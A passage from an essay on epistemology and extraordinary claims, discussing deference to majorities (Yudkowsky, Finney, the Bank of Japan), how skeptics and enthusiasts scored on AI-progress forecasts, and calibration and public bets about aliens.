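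Hanson has since pointed to more specific evidence. *Which beliefs are considered acceptable and which are not?* quotes him on brief glints of sunlight that appeared to come from large objects in high orbit before people had launched anything. He says the glints coincide with UFO reports and nuclear tests. The post itself calls the alien theory "as ridiculous now as it's ever been". That may be a fair summary of the theory's probability, but it isn't a reason to reject the new evidence. It would be better to ask questions that can be answered, such as whether flaws in old photographs could produce such glints and whether a second observatory recorded the same ones.

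### The Bank of Japan and the majority view

Thorstad also criticizes Yudkowsky's claim that Japan's central bank was creating far too little money, and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky isn't an economist, but he had read economics blogs and decided which bloggers to trust. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he uses the case to argue against "modest epistemology", the view that people should distrust their own reasoning when they disagree with experts or with most other people.

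The software developer Hal Finney held a strong version of that view. He noticed that the average person would be right more often by adopting the most popular opinion on nearly everything, so he treated the majority view as the default and thought departing from it required extraordinary evidence. He didn't think feeling sure was enough, since people on the other side feel sure too.

Yudkowsky replies that how far to trust an institution depends on what happens when it is wrong. He wouldn't try to predict a 5% move in Microsoft's share price, because anyone who finds an error in the price can make a fortune by trading on it, and the trading corrects the error. Believing one has found an easy profit there is like believing a $20 bill has lain untouched for hours on the floor of a crowded station. But nobody could profit by correcting the Bank of Japan, and its governors received no bonus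 if the economy grew, so it would not be very surprising if they were wrong.

The majority's opinion is evidence, and its strength depends on how often the majority would hold that opinion if it were false. Suppose experts who lose money when they are wrong agree on a claim 95% of the time if it is true and 5% if it is false. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 19. If experts with nothing at stake agree 80% of the time when the claim is true and 50% when it is false, the ratio is only 1.6, but Finney's rule treats both groups alike.

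Yudkowsky also argues that modest people throw away information about themselves. Most people who are dreaming don't realise it, but that doesn't mean someone awake should put the chance of being asleep at one in three. She has evidence that the dreamer lacks, even if the dreamer would say the same. This is the reference class problem again. Finney puts himself in the class of people who feel sure, and Yudkowsky wants to use a narrower class, which is risky because everyone can describe a narrow class that flatters them.

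Hanson objects to deferring to the majority because it may be defending its own position, as with priors that block change. He suggests using prediction markets, where people bet on the answers to questions, to reward those who are right when most people are wrong. But on UFOs, he still tells people who are unwilling to study the details to defer to those who do.

Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's real economic output had been falling, then grew by 2.3% after the central bank adopted a much looser policy in 2013. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett checked the official figures. Output had not been falling, apart from during the global recession a few years earlier. It grew by about 2% in 2013, and he saw no clear change in the trend afterwards. Prices didn't rise steadily either, although the bank was aiming for 2% inflation. If growth would have been much the same without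 the new policy, it has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is very weak evidence that Yudkowsky's judgement about Japan was good.

Thorstad quotes Scott Sumner, the blogger Yudkowsky had relied on most, who still thought the policy had helped but called the figure of trillions of dollars excessive. So Yudkowsky may have been right that the bank's policy had been too tight but have overstated how much that mattered.

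Thorstad treats all of this as a single extraordinary claim, which seems too harsh. Central banks make mistakes, and as Yudkowsky notes, Nobel laureates and previous Japanese governments had also criticised Japan's central bank. The claim that its policy was too tight therefore didn't have a very low prior. The claim that an amateur could confidently put the cost in the trillions had a much lower one, and Thorstad's criticism of that claim succeeds. Yudkowsky's argument about incentives doesn't support it, because bloggers also lose little by being wrong about Japan.

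### How forecasts of AI progress scored

Thorstad ends by applying the maxim to effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many of them believe that the risk of human extinction is very high now but will fall sharply later, and that AI may soon make the economy grow explosively. He reasonably asks for extraordinary evidence, but he introduces these as claims that "most observers regard as extraordinary", which is different from having a low prior. MacAskill tried to supply a low prior for a related claim by counting future people, but the result proved very sensitive to the wording.

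Forecasts provide a partial check, because skeptics and enthusiasts made predictions about AI that we can now score. In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. Four of them asked how well AI would do on particular tests and competitions, and these are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

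| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By the logarithmic score, giving 50% to each outcome would have done about 2,000 times better than the superforecasters and about 30 times better than the experts. On this small set of questions, skepticism did worse than "I don't know". But the four results are not independent, since they all depend on how fast AI improved, and a person who misjudged that would get all four wrong.

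Over the full set of questions, though, the superforecasters and the experts scored about the same. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Both groups also expected too much of green technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Being more skeptical than the experts about both technologies made the superforecasters less accurate about the four AI results but more accurate about carbon capture, so a general habit of doubting new technology didn't make forecasts consistently better or worse.

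Forecasts by people who already expected rapid progress in AI were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews predictions by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on one programming test and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test. They expected three leading AI companies to have annual revenues of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

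AI progress in 2026 surprised nearly everyone. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says he had predicted a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, but AI systems reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, which its AI agents had found. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

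Some forecasts also overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI becoming far more capable than people within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. Todd writes that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic as well. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or total economic output by now.

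These results count against anyone who dismissed fast AI progress because it sounded like science fiction. They are much weaker evidence about Thorstad's examples. Explosive economic growth hasn't begun, and high test scores don't guarantee that it will. The institute found that people who forecast the short-term questions accurately were no more or less worried about extinction than those who forecast them badly. The next group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030, but no score will show whether an estimate for 2100 was right.

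A good record may not even carry over to other questions about AI. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that some people predicted AI's abilities well by extending straight lines on graphs, but their forecasts about politics and culture were much worse. If politics increasingly determines what happens with AI, the same people's forecasts should become less reliable.

### Checking one's own priors

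The reader of The NESS who feared that skeptics would lower their priors after seeing the evidence suggested writing the prior down first. The skeptic should also write down how likely she thinks the result is if the claim is false. Otherwise she can keep her prior fixed and still discount the result by finding new doubts about the equipment. Late doubts are sometimes correct, as with the loose neutrino cable, but a good one is specific enough that people know where to look.

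The NESS replied to the reader that every standard of evidence trades false alarms against missed discoveries, and that ignoring priors produces far too many false alarms. It relied on the scientific community to average out individual biases. That works only when people's biases differ, and Hanson worries about the case where a whole field benefits from the same low prior.

Another check is to state in advance what would change your mind. Arithmetic limits how often that should happen. Suppose you give a claim a 1% probability. If your probabilities are reliable, half the claims that reach 50% turn out to be true, so a claim with more than a 2% chance of ever reaching 50% must have had more than a 1% chance of being true to begin with. The person in Sandberg's example may have been unlucky with one surprising video. But someone who moves from 1% to 50% on one strange claim in five has been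 setting priors too low, and someone who never does so on any of several thousand has probably been setting them too high or ignoring the evidence.

Calibration records can reveal this bias, but only for moderately low probabilities. If a person calls 300 things 1% likely and none of them happens, we can be about 95% sure that the true rate is no more than 1%. Checking a prior of one in a million the same way would take about three million forecasts. A good record on everyday questions makes a person's sense of what is absurd more trustworthy, but it can't confirm a tiny prior for telepathy, which still has to rest on reasons.

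Bets make people state their odds. In Econlib's *Alien Bet* (2021), the economist Bryan Caplan describes a bet with Hanson, who paid him $10. If Caplan ever becomes convinced that aliens have visited Earth during their lifetimes, he will pay Hanson $10,000, plus 5% for each year that has passed. The bet is attractive to Hanson if he thinks the chance of Caplan becoming convinced is more than about 1 in 1,000. Caplan said he would be convinced if he saw the aliens himself, if he saw technology too advanced for humans to have made, or if several major news organisations confirmed long, high-quality video.

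The bet is about whether Caplan will be convinced, which isn't quite the same as whether aliens are here. The visitors Hanson has in mind avoid giving clear evidence of themselves, so he could be right about them and still lose his $10. One reader also remarked that risking so little doesn't show much confidence.

Even a larger stake can reveal little about what a bettor believes. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic, has bet the astronomer Avi Loeb $1,000 that nobody will confirm alien visitors or technology by the end of 2030. The terms are clear, since at least two of three named scientific organisations must announce the discovery. But the money will go to the foundation for the Galileo Project, which Loeb directs, whoever wins, so he gives up little by taking a bet he expects to lose.

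Bets don't always end an argument either. In 1870 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace accepted a £500 wager from John Hampden, who believed the Earth was flat. Wallace set up poles of equal height along six miles of canal and showed through a telescope that the water curved. He then had to take Hampden to court to get his money.
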